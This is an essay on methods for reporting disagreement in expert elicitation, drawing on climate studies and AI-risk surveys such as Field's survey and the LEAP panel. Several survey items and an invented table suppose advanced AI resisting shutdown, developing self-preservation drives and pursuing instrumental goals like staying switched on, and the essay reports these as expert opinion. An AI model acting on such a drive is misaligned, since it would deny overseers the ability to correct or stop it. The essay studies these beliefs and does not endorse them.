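# Reporting schools of thought and cruxes from expert elicitation

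## What expert elicitation is and what a study can report

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting experts' judgments about something uncertain, usually as probabilities or ranges. Analysts use it when data are missing or uninformative and a decision cannot wait. Health economists use it to estimate how long patients will survive on a new treatment, climate researchers have used it to estimate how far the planet will warm, and in the last few years researchers have applied it to the harm advanced AI might do. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan draws on long experience with the climate studies and warns against treating the procedure as a cheap replacement for research.

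Most studies combine the experts' answers into a pooled estimate, a single number or distribution that represents the whole panel. This is reasonable when the answers differ a little. When they differ by a factor of more than a hundred, as they do on some questions about AI, readers may learn more from a report that shows the disagreement and explains its causes.

Many consultations with experts would not count as elicitation in the strict sense. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) reserves the word "structured" for protocols that consult more than one person, avoid free-for-all discussion and ask questions whose answers someone could in principle check. It summarizes advice to recruit between four and ten experts. In a panel smaller than five, one outlier can swing the average, and beyond about twelve, each new member adds very little. Credentials and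 peer recommendations are poor guides to who will judge uncertain facts well, so the paper suggests recruiting for diversity of background instead.

### Probabilities, distributions and conditions

In expert elicitation, a probability expresses one person's degree of belief, given the evidence they have. Elicitors insist on numbers because people interpret the same words too differently. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of a committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on terms such as "likely". The lowest probability that "likely" could cover varied between members by a factor of ten thousand.

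For a quantity such as a cost or a temperature, the expert gives a probability distribution, which shows how probable each range of values is, because one number is not enough. Morgan illustrates the method with a colleague who has often driven to the airport. Asked for the longest the drive could take in normal traffic, the colleague says 45 minutes, then remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight and raises his maximum to 65. He puts his minimum between 25 and 30 minutes, the chance of a drive under 60 minutes at 98%, and the chance of one over 40 minutes at 65%. These answers are enough to sketch a curve of the chance that the drive takes less than a given time, which rises from zero at about 25 minutes to 35% at 40, 98% at 60 and 100% at 65. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who begin from one tend to stay too close to it. Even with such precautions,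 experts usually make their ranges too narrow. In the 21 studies he summarizes, which included more than 10,000 questions, the true value should have fallen outside people's ranges 2% of the time but did so more often.

A yes-or-no event is simpler, since one person's whole distribution is just the probability of "yes". In the running example, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together two camps, meaning groups of respondents with similar forecasts or reasoning. One camp put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%.

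Behind each of those figures lie beliefs about what might happen first. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens, or does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some test of AI systems will come out by 2030, and that both camps see a 20% chance of an alarming result. The first camp would put catastrophe at 60% after an alarming result and at 10% after a reassuring one. Its overall forecast has to be the average of the two, weighted by how probable each result is:

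0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 10% = 12% + 8% = 20%

The second camp would say 0.4% after an alarming result and 0.05% after a reassuring one:

0.20 × 0.4% + 0.80 × 0.05% = 0.08% + 0.04% = 0.12%

So the two camps can agree about the test and still reach very different conclusions, because they disagree about what its result would mean.

### Two camps, several averages

Pooling forecasts of 20% and 0.12% with the arithmetic mean gives about 10%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, gives about 1.5%. It treats the disagreement as one of ratios, so the result is about thirteen times the lower forecast and one-thirteenth of the higher one. Neither camp believes either number. The camp that forecast 20% considers 1.5% far too low, while 10% is more than eighty times the other camp's forecast.

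The choice between the two means can alone determine a decision. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent the catastrophe and costs 5% of the damage the catastrophe would do. A planner who weighs cost against expected loss would buy it if the mean probability is 10% but not if it is 1.5%, even though both means come from the same expert answers.

A median can also mislead when a panel is divided. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts estimate privately, discuss their differences and estimate again. The analysts summarize the first round by its median so that outliers count for less. Using the median is sensible when a panel has one cluster of answers and a few outliers. But if eleven experts say 20% and twelve say 0.12%, the median is 0.12%, and if one of the twelve changes sides, it becomes 20%.

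The same choice arises for whole distributions. Linear pooling averages the experts' curves, so two separate humps remain, each half as high. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the curves together and favors values that all the experts find plausible. A British study of spinal fractures, *Understanding current UK practice for the incidental identification of vertebral fragility fractures*, used linear pooling because logarithmic pooling produces narrower distributions, which may make the experts seem to agree more than they did.

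Analysts can also give some experts more weight than others. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, experts first answer calibration questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon know, and those who do well get more weight in the pooled estimate. Hanea and colleagues report that such weights usually perform better than equal ones, citing an analysis of 322 experts in 63 professional studies. The method assumes that skill on the calibration questions carries over to the study's real questions. That seems reasonable for the price of a commodity next year, but it is hard to say what a representative calibration question would be for the fate of humanity by 2100.

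### What else a study can publish

A study of the two camps could replace the averages with something more informative, or report both. It could show the distribution of answers within each camp. It could draw an argument map, a diagram of a conclusion, the premises that support it and the objections to them, to show which step toward 20% the second camp rejects. It could look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. The invented test is a strong crux for the first camp, which would move from 20% to either 60% or 10%, but a weak one in absolute terms for the second, which would stay below half a percent whatever the result. Or the study could build a conditional tree, a branching set of questions in which people forecast each one assuming particular answers to the earlier ones. The tree would show that the camps agree at the first branch and disagree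 at the second.

These outputs take more work to produce than an average, from respondents as much as from analysts. They also require a different attitude to disagreement, which took time to develop.

### From consensus to opposing views

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi study in the decades after the Second World War. A Delphi study is an anonymous survey in rounds, in which experts see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Its inventors wanted the benefits of a committee without the loudest member or the majority swaying the others, and they wanted the experts to reach a consensus. *Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) describes a panel that estimated the year in which a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The first answers ran as late as 2100. In the next round, each expert saw the median and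 the range of the middle half of the answers, and anyone outside that range had to explain why. By the fourth round, the median had settled on 1990, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2000.

No such machine existed in 1990 or 2000. This miss shows that a panel can converge without getting closer to the truth, though one miss does not discredit the method. Helmer noticed that some of the convergence occurred because people without strong convictions drifted toward the median when they had to justify an extreme answer. He also noticed that a few panels settled around two values instead of converging, as if "two schools of thought" had formed. He suspected that the two sides were using different data, or reading the same data differently, and hoped that further rounds might remove the cause. If they didn't, he thought the exercise would at least have clarified each side's reasoning.

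Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969, published it in 1970 and described it at length in *The Delphi Method*, the 1975 handbook he edited with Linstone. Its purpose is to draw out the strongest possible opposing views on how to resolve a major issue. Turoff held that such an issue has no experts, only informed advocates and referees, and that the person in charge wants to see the options and the evidence for each rather than have a panel make the decision.

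Participants first state the issue, list the options and take initial positions. They then give the reasons behind their disagreements, judge one another's reasons and reconsider the options. They rate options for desirability and feasibility, and arguments for importance and validity. The scales have no neutral midpoint, because a neutral answer contributes little to a debate, but participants may always decline to judge. In their summary, the organizers point out the items on which opinion has split into opposite groups. In 1970 the US Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND ran a study of this kind on civil defense. Participants had to circle "should" or "should not" in the statements and develop the best arguments on each side.

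Turoff observed that people with strong views tend to assume at first that their opponents have misunderstood and that a few remarks will correct them. They realize only in the third round that the other side thinks it has a case, and only then do they start to argue carefully. He also saw groups that began in agreement and ended in disagreement because they had found the issue harder than it looked. Turoff considered this outcome educational, although it is a failure by the standard of the original Delphi.

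### The case for pooling, and the reply

Most studies still pool experts' judgments, for good reasons. Clemen and Winkler (1999) give the basic one, which is that people consult several experts to get as much information as possible, and a combination draws on all of them. Hanea and colleagues conclude that the combined judgment of a diverse group is more accurate than that of a single well-credentialed expert, and that a plain average often does about as well as more elaborate methods.

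Part of this is simple algebra. If each forecast's penalty is the square of its distance from the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not), the penalty for the arithmetic mean of several forecasts is never larger than their average penalty. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the first camp's 20% gets a penalty of 0.04 and the second camp's 0.12% gets almost none, for an average of 0.02, while the pooled 10% gets 0.01. If there is a catastrophe, the pool again does slightly better than the average, at 0.81 against 0.82. The pool is not guaranteed to beat the better camp, and with only two camps it never does, but it protects people who cannot tell which camp is right from relying entirely on the worse one.

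The other reason is that a forecast is often one input to a larger calculation that has room for only one value. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* argues that it can be reasonable to show a decision-maker each expert's distribution separately, but that a medical cost-effectiveness model with several other uncertain parts would then produce more scenarios than anyone could use. Of 14 health economics studies that combined experts' answers by formula or could have done so, nine averaged the distributions and one kept them separate, according to *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*.

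The main objection came from climate research, where Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. In the running example, a panel with equal numbers from each camp has an arithmetic mean of about 10%. Doubling the number from the second camp lowers the mean to about 6.7% without any new evidence about AI. Morgan chooses experts to cover the range of serious opinion in a field, not to be a representative sample, so the number of his panelists who hold a view means very little. He prefers to show each expert's judgment separately, and adds that when experts hold very different theories of how something works, the combined distribution may not describe what any of them thinks.

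Morgan also rules out pooling experts' distributions before they go into a non-linear model. For example, a disaster might require two separate failures, with one expert giving each failure a 90% chance and another giving each 10%. If both experts treat the failures as independent, the first expert's chance of disaster is 81% and the second's is 1%, which average to 41%. Averaging the inputs first gives each failure a 50% chance and the disaster a 25% chance, because it loses the information that the expert who is pessimistic about one failure is also pessimistic about the other. One of the health studies avoided this problem by running its model separately for each expert and averaging the results at the end.

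Even when an average is calculated correctly, a reader who sees only "10%" cannot tell whether everyone said roughly 10% or the experts split into two camps, or what evidence would change anyone's mind. Disagreements also have different causes, which call for different responses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, separates disputes about who is exposed to which risks, which better evidence could in principle settle, from disputes about who should bear responsibility, which depend largely on values. More data will not resolve the second kind, and averaging the answers makes a moral disagreement look like a measurement. For disagreements that remained after its rounds, the study suggests adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree decide together what would settle their dispute and then examine it jointly.

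Specialists in elicitation accept part of this. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge the argument for giving a decision-maker a set of estimates when schools of thought produce very different ones, but they hold that most users will still need a single figure. They list "when not to aggregate" among the field's open questions.

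## How respondents are sorted into camps

Before a study can report what each camp thinks, researchers have to decide who belongs to which. They sort respondents by profession or track record, by the answer each gave, by how respondents describe themselves, by labels the analyst devises, or by a statistical procedure that compares many answers at once. The choice of method affects how many camps appear and how far apart they look.

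### Sorting by a single fact or judgment

Profession and track record are convenient ways to sort respondents because researchers can establish them before anyone gives an opinion. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), compared specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Any gap between such groups is a finding, since nobody used the forecasts to form them. But group averages can hide disagreement within a profession. In one British survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that this share was the same in universities and in industry, so sorting the researchers by employer would not reveal their disagreement.

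Sorting respondents by answer needs only a cutoff, but it always produces a gap between the camps' averages, even when the answers have no natural break. Suppose 100 forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Cutting them at 50% creates two camps with averages of about 25% and 75%, and puts people who said 49% and 51% in opposite camps. In the running example, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought the "concerned" and "skeptic" groups together because they disagreed, so the distance between those groups also doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

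Respondents can also place themselves in a camp. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts which of four positions best described their view on when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The experts also rated their agreement with the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.8 among those who chose "never" and 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon. With this method the analyst doesn't have to choose a cutoff, but two people who choose "soon" may have different decades in mind. Some people will also reject a label that fits their view if it has become an insult, as "doomer" has.

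To label respondents, the analyst reads each person's reasoning and assigns a position. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts public figures into four positions by whether they think external controls on AI would be enough. Labeling can separate people who give the same probability for different reasons. It also avoids relying on the published estimates, which may not be comparable because they use different time horizons and definitions of "doom". But the analyst chooses the positions, and someone who doubts that AI will ever be powerful enough to need such controls doesn't fit any of the four well.

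### Clustering many answers

Clustering is a family of statistical methods that put people with similar answers in the same group. The table shows invented answers from six respondents, who each gave three probabilities.

| Respondent | AI can do most jobs by 2040 | Advanced AI would resist being shut down | Governments would react in time to a serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 20% |
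| B | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| E | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| F | 70% | 20% | 60% |

In k-means, the most common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups and a starting center for each. This example uses two groups, with the answers of A and D as the starting centers. The algorithm assigns each respondent to the nearer center, measuring distance by squaring the differences on the three questions, adding the squares and taking the square root. B and C are close to A, and E is close to D. F is 65 points from A and 55 from D, so F joins D's group. The algorithm then moves each center to the average of its group and reassigns everyone, repeating both steps until nobody switches. Here nobody switches after the first assignment, so the final groups are A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other.

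The result hides F's exact agreement with B about jobs. The average jobs forecast in F's group is 40%, which is not close to any member's forecast. F moves to the other group if the analyst drops the shutdown question and starts again from A and D, so the choice of questions can decide who is in which camp.

Analysts often choose the number of groups with the silhouette coefficient. For each person, it is the average distance to the nearest other group minus the average distance to the rest of the person's own group, divided by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means a good fit, and a score near 0 means the person is on a border. With two groups, F scores 0.28 and the others score between 0.66 and 0.80, for an average of 0.63. Giving F a separate group lowers the average to 0.54, so two groups fit better than three by this measure. The coefficient can't be used to test whether everyone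 belongs in one group, because the formula requires a distance to another group.

### Disaggregative Delphi and Q methodology

In *Disaggregative policy Delphi*, Tapio (2003) applied clustering to a Delphi study that did not aim for consensus. The panelists represented interest groups in Finnish transport. Tapio showed them how Finland's economic output, road traffic and carbon dioxide emissions from traffic had changed from 1970 to 1996, and asked what course their organizations thought probable and preferable for each up to 2025. The panelists also gave reasons and named policies that would lead to such a future. Tapio clustered their numerical answers, then added the arguments of each cluster's members to make a fuller scenario.

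In the second-round interviews, panelists with similar forecasts sometimes based them on different theories, so a cluster of forecasts is not necessarily a school of thought. Tapio also concedes that the researcher ultimately chooses the number of clusters, although the analysis provides grounds for the choice.

Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935, groups people by their priorities. *Bootstrapping Q Methodology to Improve the Understanding of Human Perspectives* (Zabala and Pascual, 2016) describes the usual procedure. Each respondent arranges 40 to 80 cards, each with a statement on it, on a grid from "most agree" to "most disagree". The grid has few places at the extremes, so respondents have to decide which statements matter most to them. The analyst correlates each respondent's whole arrangement with everyone else's and reduces the correlations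 to a few factors. Each factor is a typical arrangement, calculated as a weighted average of the arrangements of people who sorted the cards alike. A loading between −1 and +1 shows how closely each person matches each factor, and one person can match several.

Researchers recruit for diversity, so a Q study can find a view that few people hold but cannot estimate how common it is. The standard margins of error are also crude, because they assume that a factor defined by *p* people has a reliability of 0.8*p* / (1 + 0.8(*p* − 1)). For four people this is 0.94, regardless of how well they agree with each other.

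Analysts usually also "rotate" the factors, which means turning the axes of the analysis so that each person lies close to one. Several rotations can fit the data equally well. Akhtar-Danesh (2023), in *Impact of factor rotation on Q-methodology analysis*, reanalyzed 40 people's rankings of 19 statements about legalizing marijuana. The largest factor had 22 people without rotation and 13, 10 and 20 under three standard rotations.

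### Polis

Polis is open-source software for consultations in which participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Governments and campaigners use it with the public, but the method would work equally well with a panel of experts. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how it forms groups. The software codes the votes as +1, −1 and 0, fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes. It then reduces the table of votes to a two-dimensional map and runs k-means on it for two, three, four and five groups. It uses the silhouette coefficient to choose the number of groups, and changes the display only after choosing the same new number four times in a row.

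Polis also measures agreement across groups. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares. A statement supported by 60% of each group scores 0.36, while one supported by 90% of one group and 10% of the other scores 0.09.

The missing votes are a serious problem for the grouping. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and found that, where new statements kept arriving, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available. Polis fills in the rest with other people's average, which pulls the participant toward the center of the map. To compensate, it multiplies their distance from the center by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements voted on. At 15%, that is a factor of 2.6, which magnifies whatever those few votes happened to show. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in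 Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that the mapping technique was not designed for yes-or-no data and that some participants may end up far from the center of their own group.

Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a reported number of groups, 85 had two. Two is the lowest number Polis can choose, so this does not show that most publics split in two. Polis also starts each calculation from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched in only 70 of 112 conversations and was higher in 33. He could not reproduce the reported memberships from the published data at all. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) mentions five opinion groups, the most Polis can return, in a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation. *Opinion Groups*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis,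 acknowledges that there is no single right way to detect such groups.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Field's survey is the most direct attempt to find schools of thought among AI experts. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the AI safety researchers among them came from the fellowship program that funded the study. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. They then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again. The table shows the ratings from before the reading, with averages on a five-point scale.

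| Statement (shortened) | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far off to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
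| People can always turn off a misbehaving AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should worry about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them. All nine of their averages are whole numbers divided by seven, so there were probably seven of them.

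Field concludes that experts cluster into two worldviews. In the "controllable tool" view, AIs will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and the risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. He found these clusters by linking statements in a network when their ratings had a correlation of at least 0.25. The clusters group beliefs, and he does not assign respondents to them or count how many hold each view. The same correlations would appear even if experts were spread evenly between the two poles. The views also overlap. Since 77% agreed that researchers should worry about catastrophe and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both, assuming the same people rated both statements.

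The survey is better known for its finding on how familiar respondents were with AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. It is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and the paper's abstract wrongly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Views differed more by familiarity with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

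Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data only weakly support this. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers, and worry may lead people to read about safety rather than the reverse. The few safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, could produce part of the correlation. The readings supplied some of the missing arguments but had no clear effect on opinion, although a single short text is a weak test.

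### Testing whether the camps are real

K-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, even when opinion is continuous. Cutting a bell curve in the middle leaves only 36% of the original variance within the halves, which can look like a successful division into camps. *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) describes a test called SigClust. The analyst simulates many data sets from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same spread as the real answers, clusters each one, and checks whether the real groups are tighter than the simulated ones.

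If the real answers are no more clustered than data simulated without camps, they provide no evidence of separate camps. If they are more clustered, the result depends on whether the simulated data realistically represented opinion without camps, as *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) points out. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe tend to bunch near zero with a long tail of higher answers, so they could fail to match a bell curve without forming two camps. Data simulated from a single skewed distribution would be a fairer comparison.

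Sorting respondents by their answer to a question guarantees that the camps will differ on that question, so researchers should look for differences on other questions. *Testing for Unobserved Heterogeneity via k-means Clustering* (2019) forms groups on one part of the data and tests them on another. A survey could form camps from half of its questions and compare them on the other half. A difference on the second half would show that the sorting captured something stable, but it would also appear if opinions varied along a smooth spectrum without distinct camps.

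When the sample is small, the analyst should check the camps with a bootstrap. This means drawing respondents at random from the original list, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the old one, and then running the whole analysis again. After many rounds, the analyst can see which people nearly always end up in the same camp and which move between camps. Zabala and Pascual apply this to Q methodology to get a separate margin of error for each statement and each respondent. They cite earlier work in which using subsamples changed the interpretation remarkably when there were more than two factors or when only a few people defined a factor. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, found no established way to calculate in advance how many respondents are enough, so they ran simulations that varied the size, number and separation of the groups.

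Resampling cannot reveal a camp whose members the researchers did not recruit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, included only nine who reported working at a frontier AI company and only two who reported being in Africa. Weighting cannot easily correct for this because nobody knows the make-up of the population of AI experts. Pew Research Center left its survey of AI experts unweighted for that reason, although it weights its surveys of American adults to match the population.

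The simplest check is to show every respondent as a dot, colored by camp, so readers can see whether the space between the groups is empty or many people like F fall there. Polis can display such a map, but people close together on it may still disagree about matters lost in the reduction to two dimensions. A plot of the raw answers to the main question avoids this problem.

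## Reporting a separate distribution for each expert or camp

Researchers can show that experts disagree by publishing each person's distribution separately, without sorting anyone into camps. For a panel of ten or twenty people, these distributions fit on one page. Larger panels need a summary that leaves out some detail, such as one curve per camp or a pooled curve with its parts drawn beside it.

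### What each kind of chart shows

The usual chart for a small panel has one box plot per expert, stacked above a shared scale. *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues, 2007) uses this design for interviews with climate scientists. A line runs from the lowest value the expert considers possible to the highest. Tick marks enclose the middle 90% of the expert's probability, a box encloses the middle 50%, and a dot marks the median. The width of a box shows how unsure that expert is, and the distance between boxes shows how much the experts disagree. If two boxes don't overlap, at least one of them doesn't contain the true value.

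Box plots hide the shape of a distribution. An expert who expects either a very small change or a very large one gets a wide box, and the median may be a value she thinks unlikely. A density curve would show both peaks, but a dozen curves on one chart are hard to tell apart.

A chart with one curve per camp is easier to read, but each curve is a pooled estimate of that camp's members and can hide a split among them. For a yes-or-no event, each member gives only one number, so the clearest display is a row of dots for each camp. An ordinary axis from 0% to 100% would make very small probabilities, such as the skeptics' 0.12% in the running example, indistinguishable from zero. A logarithmic axis would separate 0.12% from 0.01%, but it cannot show an answer of zero.

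When a report plots the pooled curve beside the individual ones, readers have a single distribution to use in their calculations and can check whether it resembles anyone's view.

### How climate researchers set the pattern

*Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (Morgan and Keith, 1995) is the model for this kind of report. Morgan and Keith asked 16 leading American climate scientists how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Fifteen of them centered their distributions between roughly 2 and 3.5°C. The other gave a narrow distribution centered at about 0.3°C. If the 16 distributions were averaged with equal weights, that scientist's would make up one-sixteenth of the combined curve. Readers would see a small hump near zero and could not tell whether one scientist was nearly certain of such low warming or all 16 gave it a 6% chance.

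Zickfeld and Levermann's group, which included Morgan and Keith, studied the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north and return cold water at depth. They spent two years developing a 60-page interview protocol, then questioned 12 experts in person in 2004, usually for five to seven hours each. They chose experts from different scientific backgrounds and schools of thought, and did not ask them to reach a consensus. The group explains that an outlier may be right and that those who agree may all be wrong. The paper lists the experts' names but identifies each one in the charts by a random number. The numbers stay the same throughout, so readers can follow one expert's reasoning from question to question.

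The experts largely agreed on the current's present strength. Their median estimates ranged from 14 to 18 million cubic meters of water per second, while climate models ranged from 10 to 30. They disagreed much more about whether warming would make the circulation collapse. The experts drew lines showing the probability that a collapse would occur, or become unavoidable, by 2100 at different levels of warming. Three considered it impossible, eight gave it some chance and one did not answer. At 4°C of warming, three experts put the probability at 40% or more. At 6°C, four put it at 50% or more, including two who put it at 90%.

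If all 11 lines extend to 6°C, these figures imply an average between 27% and 44%. But five of the 11 experts were below 10% and four were at 50% or higher, so at most two could have held a view close to the average.

One respondent, Expert 9, considered a recovery and a collapse of the circulation equally likely, partly because he thought climate models captured some of the relevant processes poorly. If all 12 members of a panel agreed with him, their pooled forecast would be the same as that of a panel in which six were sure of recovery and six were sure of collapse. The unanimous panel would need new evidence about the ocean. In the divided panel, at least one side must be wrong, and a good next step would be to find out why the two sides read the existing evidence differently.

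The same study shows how much one outlier can raise a mean. The interviewers asked how much society should spend each year on various kinds of climate research if it spent $500 million on the Atlantic circulation. For research on social and economic impacts and adaptation, the mean answer was about $4.5 billion because one expert said $50 billion. Without his answer, the mean falls below $400 million. The median of all 12 answers is $150 million.

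Individual answers also let readers spot inconsistencies that a pooled figure would hide. Experts 4 and 7 gave collapse a fairly high probability at 4°C in one task and a low probability in another that implied the same warming. The answers could be compatible, because a collapse can become unavoidable by 2100 without being complete, but when the researchers asked Expert 4, he could not readily reconstruct his thinking.

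In *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 climate scientists about three scenarios for the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. Even for a moderate increase in this heat by 2050, the experts' median forecasts of warming since 2000 ran from 0.8 to 1.8°C, and some of their middle-50% ranges did not overlap. Most expected 20 more years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly.

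These charts assume that a probability distribution can represent what an expert knows. Millner, Calel and colleagues tested this in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists uncertainty* by having climate scientists make choices that depended on how much the planet would warm. A non-negligible share chose in ways that no single distribution could explain, because they considered their own knowledge too ambiguous. A separate curve for each expert can therefore still overstate how definite that expert's beliefs are.

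### Uncertainty and disagreement in a large AI panel

Giving each expert a separate box works for a dozen experts, but several hundred boxes would not fit on a page. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of this size, LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed roughly every month since June 2025. In the first three surveys, or "waves", the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Each wave has five or six questions, and respondents explain their answers in writing. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year's participation, and the researchers award prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations.

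The respondents differed from the full group the researchers had invited. For example, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Weighting the answers to match the invited group did not meaningfully change the overall results, but weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded.

For most quantities, respondents give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles of their own distribution. The researchers fit a curve to each person's three numbers and average the curves into a pooled distribution. They split its variance into the average variance of the individual curves, which measures people's own uncertainty, and the variance of the curves' means, which measures disagreement between people.

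In one question, experts forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. Their median forecast was 18%. The paper reports three easily confused ranges around this figure.

| Range | Work hours assisted in 2030 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' median forecasts | 9% to 30% | Disagreement between experts |
| Median of the experts' 25th percentiles to median of their 75th | 9% to 28% | A typical expert's own uncertainty |
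| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | Both together |

The top two ranges are almost identical, but either could have been much wider than the other. On this question, experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 53% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 47%. For 2025, the shares were 65% and 35%. The standard deviation of the pooled distribution was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030, so the part due to disagreement grew from about 3 points to about 15. The experts became less sure of their own forecasts as they looked further ahead, and their disagreement grew even faster than that uncertainty.

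Across the questions that allowed respondents to express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from differences between individuals. This split is an average over very different questions, and it depends on the shape of the curves the researchers fitted, especially in the tails. Experts also tend to make their ranges too narrow, so the 49% may be too low.

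Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. Most of the disagreement was within each profession, so plotting a separate curve for each one would have revealed little, and the four similar curves could have misled readers into thinking that experts agree.

### What a panel's median can hide

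LEAP also asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, and only one had been solved when the panel answered. The median expert said 60%. A quarter of the experts said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%.

AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, in November 2026, a year after the paper's release. Under the squared penalty described earlier, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16, while 81% scores about 0.04 and 30% scores 0.49. One outcome can't show that 60% was too low, because events with a 60% probability should happen more often than not. The proof came 14 years before the 2040 deadline, but a probability for that deadline alone doesn't show how soon anyone expected it. The panel's probabilities for earlier dates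 would be a stricter test. The published quartiles at least show that many experts had considered such a result likely and many others had not.

In late 2025, LEAP asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. The top quarter of superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030. A reader who saw only the median would know that the panel was too cautious, but not that some members expected much faster progress.

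The panel's eighth wave, conducted in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first. Respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

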